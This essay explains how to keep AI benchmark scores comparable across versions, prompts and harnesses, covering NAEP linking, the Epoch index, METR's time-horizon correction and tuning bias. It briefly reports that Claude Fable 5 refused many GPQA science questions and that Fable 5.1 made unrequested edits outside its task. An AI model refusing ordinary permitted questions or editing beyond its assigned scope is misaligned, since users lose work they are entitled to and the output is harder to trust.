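A rank reversal is harder to correct. Any correction that uses only the old score and converts higher old scores to higher new ones keeps the models in their original order. If one anchor model beats another on the old version but clearly loses to it on the new one, no such correction can be right for both. The ranking of the two Claude Opus models may have reversed in this way on CORE-Bench when the harness changed.

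School testers can also link versions by putting a set of old questions into the new test. In *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, Kolen says these shared questions must represent the content of the whole test and must appear in the same context each time. The second condition reflects the lesson of 1986. For an AI benchmark, the context includes the system prompt, the tools and any earlier tasks in the same conversation.

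Shared questions can also become easier or harder without anyone editing them. Kolen describes a NAEP science question on acid rain that became easier between 1978 and 1988, presumably because the news covered the subject more rather than because pupils had learned more science. A benchmark task can become easier in the same way if its solution appears on the web and then in training data. NAEP's analysts check whether each repeated question still behaves as it did before, and they drop those that have changed a lot. Someone evaluating AI models can do the same by looking for old tasks whose pass rates have risen much faster than those of similar tasks.

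### Correcting a score or starting a new series

Developers need anchors when a revision changes what the model sees or does. If they only removed tasks or changed the grader, they can instead recalculate the old scores from stored results, replies or files.

A constant correction, which adds the same number of points to every old score, is valid if the anchors show similar shifts across the range and no clear reversals. It also has to be plausible near 0% and 100%, where scores have little room to move. Even a simple repair can fail this test. Suppose a fraction q of the tasks was impossible because of errors in the key, and the repaired tasks are about as hard as the others. The new score is then

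new score = old score / (1 − q)

If q, the share of tasks that were unsolvable before they were repaired, is 10%, a model at 36% rises to 40%, a gain of 4 points, while a model at 81% rises to 90%, a gain of 9. The stronger model gains more because it can solve more of the repaired tasks.

Fable 5 ran only on the corrected version of WorkBench, so its score on the old version is unknown. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one. An evaluator can use that rise to estimate Fable 5's old score, but the estimate depends on how they apply the rise to Fable 5.

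| Assumption about the corrections | Fable 5's estimated score on the old version (%) | Gain over GPT-4 on the old version |
|---|---|---|
| Every model gains 8 points | 89.7 | 40.7 |
| The faulty tasks were impossible for every model | 84.0 | 35.0 |
| Every model's odds of success rise by the same factor | 96.9 | 47.9 |

For the second row, GPT-4's two scores imply that 14% of the old tasks were impossible, which happens to match the wider count of 90 to 95 affected tasks. This match favors the second assumption, although some of the affected tasks were possible. For example, the old grader rejected charts that ended on the current day in the simulated workplace but accepted the same charts if they ended a day earlier. The third assumption is the least plausible for a strong model. Wrong answer keys limited the old scores, and Fable 5 could have reached 96.9% only by passing most of the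 faulty tasks.

The estimates differ by 13 points even though all three fit GPT-4 perfectly. Running Fable 5, or another model with a similar score, on the old version would show which assumption is closest. The 40.7-point gain on the corrected version doesn't depend on these assumptions, because both models ran on that version.

When two versions of a benchmark test different abilities, no correction makes their scores interchangeable. Kolen distinguishes equating from weaker forms of linking. Equating adjusts for small differences in difficulty between tests built to the same detailed specification, so that either test can be used in place of the other. Weaker forms of linking can relate tests with different content, but they rely on strong assumptions. One is that the relationship found in one year also holds in others, which testers can check only by repeating the study.

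AI benchmarks may need such checks more often than school tests. Pupils in one year resemble pupils from two years earlier, but a new model may reason at length, call tools differently or have been trained on tasks like those in the benchmark. A link based on models from 2024 can therefore fail for models from 2026, even if it was accurate when the evaluator made it.

NAEP has sometimes given up on linking old and new assessments. Haertel notes that the 1969–70 writing assessment could not be connected to the next one, in 1984, so the published trend restarted that year. NAEP's governing board dropped science from the 2004 trend assessment because the questions were badly out of date and nobody knew how to create comparable replacements. An AI benchmark should likewise start a new series if its anchors show clear reversals, if their shifts vary too much to predict, or if the new tasks measure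 something else. The old scores remain valid under the old version's name, and a chart can show the two series with a gap between them.

Kolen also discusses running the old and new versions side by side for several rounds. This is safer because, if the first attempt to link them fails, the old trend continues while researchers collect more data. But it costs more, and readers may find two scales confusing. The two versions can also show different trends for the same period. For example, NAEP's main writing assessment showed larger relative gains in high school than its long-term series, which had different questions and procedures.

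### A common scale for many benchmarks

New benchmarks usually replace old ones before the old ones reach 100%, so few models have scores on all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale and uses the models they share as links. Ho and colleagues (2025) describe the underlying statistical model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

score of model m on benchmark b ≈ σ[α(C − D)], where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

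- C is the capability of model m, the same number for every benchmark.
- D is the difficulty of benchmark b, the same number for every model.
- α is the slope of benchmark b, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability.
- σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. The fitting procedure estimates the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores together.

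This method can compare two models that have taken none of the same tests. If an old model and a middle one both took an easy benchmark, and the middle one and a new one both took a hard benchmark, the middle model serves as an anchor linking the other two. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so the developers have to set them by convention. For example, adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged. A ten-point difference on the index is also not a difference of ten percentage points on any test.

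The formula has no term for the protocol. If every model takes a benchmark under the same unhelpful prompt, and the prompt hurts them all to a similar degree, the benchmark looks harder but the models can still be compared. But if old models keep their published scores while new models use a better harness that adds 0.5 to α(C − D), then with α = 1, an estimate from this benchmark alone would overstate the new models' capability by 0.5 units. Including results from other benchmarks reduces the error, unless their protocols changed at the same time.

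An evaluator can reduce this problem by treating the two protocols as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope, and using models that ran under both to compare them. The formula still can't capture many interactions between models and protocols. As long as both slopes are positive, it predicts a higher score for the more capable of two models on every benchmark. If the models' ranking reverses because each works better with a different harness, the formula treats the reversal as error. The index is therefore better suited to describing broad progress over years than to ranking two models of similar capability.

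### Changes in the analysis

A trend can also change when the tasks, models and answers stay the same but the calculation changes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reports a model's time horizon, the length of task it is likely to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. In March 2026, METR said that correcting a mistake in the calculation had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

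METR's suite has about 230 tasks, and each model usually attempts each task eight times. For each model, METR fits the curve

p = σ[β(log h − log t)]

- p is the model's chance of success.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the time horizon, since p is 50% when t = h.
- β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

This has the same form as the formula behind the Epoch index, with log h as the model's capability and log t as the task's difficulty. METR bases difficulty on how long the task takes humans instead of estimating it from the models' scores, and it gives each model its own slope.

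Until March 3, 2026, the calculation also included a penalty on large values of β, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. For example, if a model's curve passes through 80% at one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) hours, which is 4 hours when β = 1 and about 5.7 hours when β = 0.8. In METR's data, the penalty tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so it made progress look faster than it was.

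METR recalculated the horizon of every model it had measured, so old and new estimates again use the same method. Comparing an older model's horizon from a chart made before March with a newer model's from a later chart would mix two analyses.

The mistake had a larger effect on recent models because they were close to the limit of the task suite. METR had results on version 1.1 of the suite for 20 models, from GPT-4's March 2023 snapshot to GPT-5.3-Codex. Running each new model on the same tasks extends the trend line without a link between versions. But the suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and as models succeed on most of its tasks, fewer remain for estimating where their success falls to 50%. The estimate of that point then depends more on the shape of the curve.

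A model's results on short tasks can strongly affect its estimated time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, the longest at the time. When METR recalculated the estimate as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, it fell to 9 hours. The model's few failures on these easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks.

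Other defensible choices also change the result. Fitting a different curve shape lowers recent models' horizons by up to 35%, and capping task lengths at eight hours lowers them by 10% to 15%. Leaving out the public tasks reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to about 7 hours, but changes most other models' horizons by only 5% to 10%. The difference comes almost entirely from a few AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

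Most of these alternatives stay within METR's published margins of error, which often range from half to double the estimate. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. An extended trend line is therefore most reliable while new models still fail a good share of the longest tasks. After that, the evaluator needs to add longer tasks and run older models on them too.

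### Version labels

Many of these problems are easier to handle if every score is labeled with the version that produced it. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare agent tests with benchmarks for graphics chips, which record the rest of the computer, the software and the benchmark version because any of them can affect the result. The researchers likewise want the harness and environment versions reported with every agent score, and they treat scores as directly comparable only when they were obtained under compatible conditions.

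A benchmark's version label should change whenever a revision could alter any model's score, even if the developers consider the revision minor. It helps to give the tasks, the grader and the analysis separate version numbers, so readers can tell which part changed. METR's March correction, for example, changed only the analysis, so a reader who knew that could still compare the underlying pass rates with earlier ones.

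A note that two scores come from different benchmark versions helps readers only if it appears wherever the scores are compared. Styles and Miller warn that 2024 and 2026 scores on WorkBench are not directly comparable, and they note in the caption of their main chart that GPT-4's result comes from the older benchmark and harness. But their abstract gives GPT-4's 43% alongside Fable 5's 98% without mentioning the different versions, and the 57% appears only in an appendix.

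## Choosing between strict replication and adaptation

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic chose strict replication for one benchmark and adaptation for another. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, gives a model an issue to fix in an open-source project. The benchmark fails any change to a file outside the task, even a helpful one. At high effort, Fable 5.1 sometimes edited a comment or a documentation page elsewhere, and it scored below its predecessor, Fable 5. An instruction to be brief reduced these edits, but Anthropic reported the scores from the official version.

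In the other benchmark, BenchCAD, a model writes code that reproduces an industrial part from several views of it. Anthropic corrected a typo in the prompt that had swapped the camera positions. It also made the grader accept a kind of shape that had caused errors even when the geometry was right.

Both choices are reasonable, though many cases are less clear than these two. FrontierCode tests whether a project could merge the change without further editing, so unrequested edits are part of what it measures. The wrong camera labels and rejected shapes had nothing to do with the skill that BenchCAD tests.

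### The case for strict replication

An evaluator who can change the protocol after seeing the score may keep changing it until the new model does well, even without meaning to favour it. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines this risk for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It found that giving one model its best prompt and leaving the others on their defaults noticeably changed the leaderboard. Strict replication prevents such tuning because the prompt was fixed before the new model arrived.

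An unchanged test also shows what will break when a model changes, as it did when GPT-4 added code fences to its output in June 2023. Following instructions is itself an ability, and adapting the prompt can hide a weakness in it. If Anthropic had reported FrontierCode scores only with the extra instruction, readers would not have learned that Fable 5.1 tends to make unrequested edits at high effort.

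However, the developers of the old protocol may have tried several prompts on the models of the time and kept the one that worked best, as the company in Tripathi and colleagues' migration study did. Repeating that prompt preserves the old model's advantage. Supporters of strict replication can reply that the bias is at least the same for every new model, and that an evaluator who favors one of them cannot increase it. This is a good reply when the new model does slightly worse under the old prompt, but not when the API rejects the request, because an error message is not evidence about the model's ability.

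### The case for adaptation

A mathematics score supports a claim about mathematical ability only if most of the failures are mathematical errors. Once a model starts losing points for boxing its answers, the score partly measures formatting, even if the test is repeated exactly.

Adaptation also has a practical advantage. Companies often tune a prompt for each model they consider, so a test with one fixed prompt may lead them to choose the wrong model. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimization before Evaluation* with five models from 2024 and eight datasets, five of them from business software. A program rewrote the instructions separately for each model, using GPT-4o to criticise the drafts. With the rewritten instructions, the best model on GSM8K changed from a closed one to an open one with only 8 billion parameters.

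Across the eight datasets, the rankings before and after tuning had an average Kendall's τ of 0.23. Ignoring ties, about 62% of model pairs kept their order, compared with the 50% expected for unrelated rankings. But five models form only ten pairs, so each swapped pair lowers τ by 0.2. A swap between two models with nearly equal scores also means little. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once and included no reasoning models.

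Other studies found similar changes. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared the fixed prompts of Stanford's HELM with more structured ones. The best prompt raised average accuracy by 6% and changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. The reasoning model o3 Mini gained less than the smaller open models when the prompt asked for step-by-step working. But current models can still change rank. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started below GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor on 559 chess puzzles and overtook both after prompt optimization.

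The main danger of adaptation is that evaluators may tune more for the new model than for the old one. They read the new model's failures because they are writing about that model, so they notice the faults that hurt it. The old model may have only a published score, or may no longer be available. In that case, even honest repairs mostly help the new model. For example, if Chen and colleagues had removed the non-code text only from the June 2023 replies, they would have missed how much the same repair helped GPT-3.5's March replies.

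Unequal help can also favour the older model. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models needed a complex helper harness to play Pokémon, while Claude Fable 5 finished the game using only screenshots. Comparing only how far each model got would understate the improvement.

Supporters of adaptation can reply that evaluators should apply every repair to every model, put the same effort into tuning each one, and tune on separate tasks. This largely answers the objection if evaluators can still run the old model.

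### Policies between the two

The most cautious form of adaptation is to make the smallest repair that restores the test and apply it to every model. Anthropic did this for its own models on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 tasks in which an agent operates a computer. The developers had revised the tasks, and Anthropic had reported further faults in the setup and grading. It ran Fable 5.1 on the corrected release and reran two older models under the same conditions. Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the available credit, compared with 75.4% for Opus 5 and 72.9% for Fable 5. Anthropic said these results replaced the figures in its earlier card.

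The policy is harder to apply to competitors' models. In the BenchCAD comparison, Anthropic ran its own models on 1,000 files with the repaired code, but took GPT-5.6 Sol's score from OpenAI, which had used all 17,900 files. Anthropic had found that the smaller sample gives nearly the same scores as the full set, but the comparison is fair only if OpenAI's run had equivalent repairs.

Evaluators can also reduce the influence of a lucky wording by averaging over a set of prompts that they declare in advance. *BLOOM* (2022), which describes an open multilingual model, used several prompts per task that were written before the model's release and not refined on any model. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 across three prompts, while the best and worst of the 15 models were 0.242 apart. Some models moved up to seven places,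 mostly in the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, but the strongest and weakest groups stayed separate.

An average over prompts can hide how well a model does with a suitable one. *State of What Art?* (2024) describes a rhyming task on which two models tied for first place, at 0.74, when each was scored on its best prompt, but averaged 0.17 and 0.15 over all prompts. The maximum is more useful to a developer who can search for a good prompt, and the average to someone whose users will phrase requests in their own way. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, reports both, along with a score that combines them. An average also depends on which prompts are in the set. If most were written for base models, the average favours base models, even if the evaluator declared the set in advance.

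For agents, the evaluator can choose a harness for each model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, where it scored 55.8%, and quoted a public score of 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex CLI. This comparison is sensible for someone choosing between the two products, but it doesn't show how much of the 18.5-point gap comes from the models.

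Testing an older model with a different harness can also make progress look larger than it is. OfficeQA Pro asks questions about old US Treasury documents. Fable 5.1 scored 69.0% when Anthropic supplied the documents as extracted text, and Fable 5's sibling model, Mythos 5, scored 67.1% with extracted text. Databricks, the benchmark's developer, measured 57.9% for Fable 5 but supplied the documents as images, so the 11-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may largely reflect the change in format. Anthropic warned readers about the different formats in the card.

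The most generous policy is to try several formats and report the best score. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) did this in *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French-English models. They noticed that some chat models did better on certain tasks without their chat template, so they ran each model both ways and reported the higher score for each task. This kept a format mismatch from hiding a model's ability. The rule treats every model alike and needs only two runs per task, but it slightly inflates the scores.

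### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a model is equally good under two protocols, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ. The higher of two scores X and Y equals their average plus half the distance between them:

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2

The average is correct in expectation, so the bias is half the expected distance. The difference X − Y has a standard deviation of σ√2, and the expected size of a normal variable with mean zero is its standard deviation times √(2/π). The bias is therefore

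½ × σ√2 × √(2/π) = σ/√π

When σ is 2 points, which is typical of a test with about 600 questions, the best score is 1.1 points too high on average. The bias grows with the number of protocols the evaluator tries.

| Equally good protocols tried | Expected excess of the best score (points, σ = 2) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 |

If an evaluator tries ten prompts on the new model and one on the old, the new model gains an expected lead of 3 points from noise alone.

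The bias shrinks when one protocol is clearly better, because noise then rarely changes which one is chosen. If the two true scores are 5 points apart, the reported score exceeds the chosen protocol's true score by only about 0.2 points. The bias also shrinks when the errors are correlated, as they usually are when both protocols use the same questions. A correlation of 0.75 halves the 1.1-point bias.

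Under Godey and colleagues' rule, a model that does equally well with and without its template therefore gets a slightly larger bonus than one that strongly prefers one format. If σ is 2, the difference is at most about a point. Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove the bonus, because each task's score is too high on average. The rule is acceptable for finding large differences between models, but a lead of less than a point could come from the rule.

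A score that depends on one exact format may be a sign that the model has memorised the test. When Godey and colleagues deliberately trained a model on data that was more than 75% benchmark material, it memorised the tests, and its scores collapsed if the prompt differed even slightly from the training format. Reporting only the best format would hide this sign, so evaluators should publish both scores.

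*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) found that the measured advantage of the best-scoring prompt exceeded its true advantage by roughly the amount that noise would predict. A model wrote four new versions of its instructions at a time, and the researchers checked the best-scoring one on separate questions. They did this in nine settings, using between 8 and 256 questions to select the best version.

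Choosing the top model on a leaderboard inflates its score in the same way. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this inflation by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimated that the top score was 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. The two leading models on SWE-bench Verified tied at 79.2%, which the method lowered to 78.3%. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this correction.

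### Equal effort and separate tasks

The simplest remedy is to choose the prompt using one set of questions and report its score on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that reusing the same questions biases the score even though the model learns nothing from them, because the person or program choosing the prompt favours whichever one happened to suit those questions.

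Setting tasks aside for choosing the prompt makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator has 600 questions and uses half of them to choose the prompt, the standard error of the final score rises from 2 points to 2.8. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a more efficient way to use the questions in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. The evaluator first uses a separate set of tasks to tune the prompts and fix a shortlist. The evaluator then splits the remaining tasks many times, using one part of each split to weight the shortlisted prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results. In tests on MMLU-Pro with eleven open-weight models, this method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt.

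However, the weights in the main experiments are very even. Each prompt's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, with scores between 0 and 1, so a prompt that scores 0.8 gets only 1.22 times the weight of one that scores 0.6. The resulting estimate is close to the average of the shortlist. A company that deploys only the best prompt may do better than it suggests.

Separate tasks remove the bias in each model's score but not an imbalance in effort. A model that gets 20 attempts at a good prompt will often end up with a better one than a model that gets two. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a model's performance as a function of its tuning budget B:

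θ(B) = expected score on new tasks after tuning with budget B

A fair comparison gives both models the same tuning budget B, chosen in advance. Reporting results at several budgets is more informative, because one model may score higher with default prompts and the other after tuning. The budget can be a number of candidate prompts, a number of test calls or an amount of money, and the choice matters if one model costs ten times as much per call.

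Equal budgets still don't guarantee equally good tuning. In the chess study, two of the optimisation methods found no acceptable new prompt and returned the original. The starting prompt may also already suit the old model. An evaluator can reduce this advantage by starting both models from a plain description of the task. If people are doing the tuning, the evaluator should also limit their hours and have them read the same number of failed replies from each model.

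### Declaring what is being compared

Some disputes over fairness arise because people want to compare different things. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. The scores compare the models under a particular harness if both used the same one, but they compare two complete systems if each model had a separately optimised harness.

Under their 2026 proposal, evaluators decide two things before running any tests. The first is the candidate boundary, which separates what is being compared from the test conditions. A prompt is a test condition when the candidate is a model, but part of the candidate when the candidate is a complete agent.

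The second is a policy for everything outside that boundary. The evaluator can fix a condition by keeping it identical, match it by giving each candidate an equivalent version, or vary it on purpose to test whether the result is robust. Any other difference that could affect the score is a confounder. Matching is sometimes unavoidable. For example, OpenAI's strict tool format requires every field to be present but lets optional ones be empty, while Google's Gemini accepts only some of the usual ways to describe a tool, so the same tool may need two descriptions.

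Under this scheme, strict replication fixes the protocol, while a careful adaptation matches it. Choosing a harness for each model means evaluating systems rather than models. Zhu and colleagues want leaderboards to have separate tracks for models and systems and to show robustness results within each. They also want claims worded to match the evaluation's design. A result from a shared harness supports "this model did better under this configuration", and a range of scores across declared conditions supports a claim about that range.

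One objection is that a standard harness would hold back agent research by giving no credit for better planning or memory. Zhu and colleagues answer that the systems track credits these improvements without attributing them to the model. Another objection is that evaluators should test the products people use. Zhu and colleagues agree when the goal is to compare systems, but a product designed around one model makes a poor reference harness for others, because a new model's score would partly measure how well it fits that product.

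The scheme also helps with refusals. Zhu and colleagues argue that when a provider's filter blocks a request before the model can answer, the evaluator should record this separately from a wrong answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI let Claude Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5 refused, and the combination scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. With refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, so Opus 4.8 had supplied correct answers to nearly 38% of the questions. Neither score measures how much science Fable 5 knows, because the first is for a system of two models and the second is for Fable 5 with its safeguards and no fallback.

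The proposal leaves open whether a particular repair is justified. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a reference harness is never neutral and that people may disagree about which conditions are equivalent. An evaluator could declare every detail of a protocol that still suits one model much better than another, though readers would at least know which protocol produced the result.

### How Anthropic discloses changes

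In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says only that scores on CursorBench, a coding benchmark, are not comparable with those in earlier cards, which used older versions of the benchmark. It gives more detail for DRACO, a set of research tasks, explaining that the original judge, Gemini 3 Pro, is no longer available and that Claude Opus 4.6 replaced it. The original DRACO paper found that changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the systems' ranking. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing its scores with the paper's.

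Other notices do not include the size of the change. For example, Anthropic updated its grading software for Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark to display tracked changes in documents correctly and to recover from replies that hit the token limit, but it does not report how much either fix changed the scores. Regrading one older model's stored work with the old and new software would have shown this.

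Small errors in a description can also make a later replication fail. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gave a limit of 1 million tokens for one test, and Anthropic corrected this to no limit six days later. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 gave the wrong effort level for the model's best result on Vending-Bench, which Anthropic also corrected. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified" throughout. Anyone who followed the original text could have run a different test. The dated changelogs make these corrections easy to find.

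### A worked decision

Suppose a chemistry test has 1,000 questions with four options each. The prompt ends with the start of the model's reply, "Answer: (", so the next token is a letter. The old model accepts this. The new model's API rejects it and, like Claude Opus 5.5's, doesn't let users turn thinking off.

The evaluator first has to decide what the test should measure. If it should measure what a model can answer without reasoning first, no request to the new model can reproduce the test, and the series has to end with the old model. If it should measure knowledge of chemistry, the evaluator can let both models think before answering.

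The evaluator then writes down the new protocol before seeing any test scores. Both models will answer through structured output, in a field that accepts only A, B, C or D, with the same effort setting, the default temperature and a high output limit. The evaluator tries three prompt wordings on 100 questions separate from the test and keeps the wording that most reliably gets a letter from both models. Because accuracy plays no part in this choice, the evaluator has little room to favour either model.

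The evaluator now runs each possible combination three times. The scores here are invented.

| Average score (%) | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer, no thinking | 71.0 | Request rejected |
| Structured output, no thinking | 70.2 | Not available |
| Structured output, thinking on | 78.4 | 84.1 |

The report records the rejected request as an error, not as a score of zero. The middle row separates two changes that the new protocol makes at once. For the old model, replacing the prefilled answer with structured output lowered the score by 0.8 points, and adding thinking then raised it by 8.2. The new model leads by 5.7 points when both models use thinking. Comparing its 84.1% with the old model's 71.0% under the old protocol would have shown a gain of 13.1 points, but more than half of that gain comes from the change in protocol.

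Several checks come before publication:

- The old model's new score with the prefilled answer should match its published one. If it doesn't, something besides the prefill has changed.
- The evaluator compares the old model's answers question by question, because a small net change can hide many individual ones. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), a net change of one correct answer on a legal test concealed 13 to 17 changed results, around a third of the questions. If switching to structured output changes many more answers than a rerun does, the two formats are not equivalent, even with similar totals.
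- Refusals, missing answers and replies that hit the limit need separate counts for each model.
- Both models take the test once more with a plain instruction to end with the letter. If the new model's lead disappears, the evaluator should report both results and not name a winner.
- The report should include the number of tokens each model used.

To find the margin of error, the evaluator averages the three runs for each question and subtracts the old model's result from the new one's. If the 1,000 differences have a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error of their mean is 40/√1000, or about 1.3 points. The 95% range for the lead is then 3.2 to 8.2 points.

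If the checks find no problem, the evaluator can publish this:

> With structured answers and thinking turned on for both models, the new model answered 84.1% of 1,000 chemistry questions correctly and the old model answered 78.4%, a difference of 5.7 points (95% range 3.2 to 8.2). The new model's API rejects the prefilled answers used in earlier reports, so these scores start a new series.

If the provider had retired the old model, the evaluator could still start a new series with the 84.1% result, but would need anchor models to claim an improvement.
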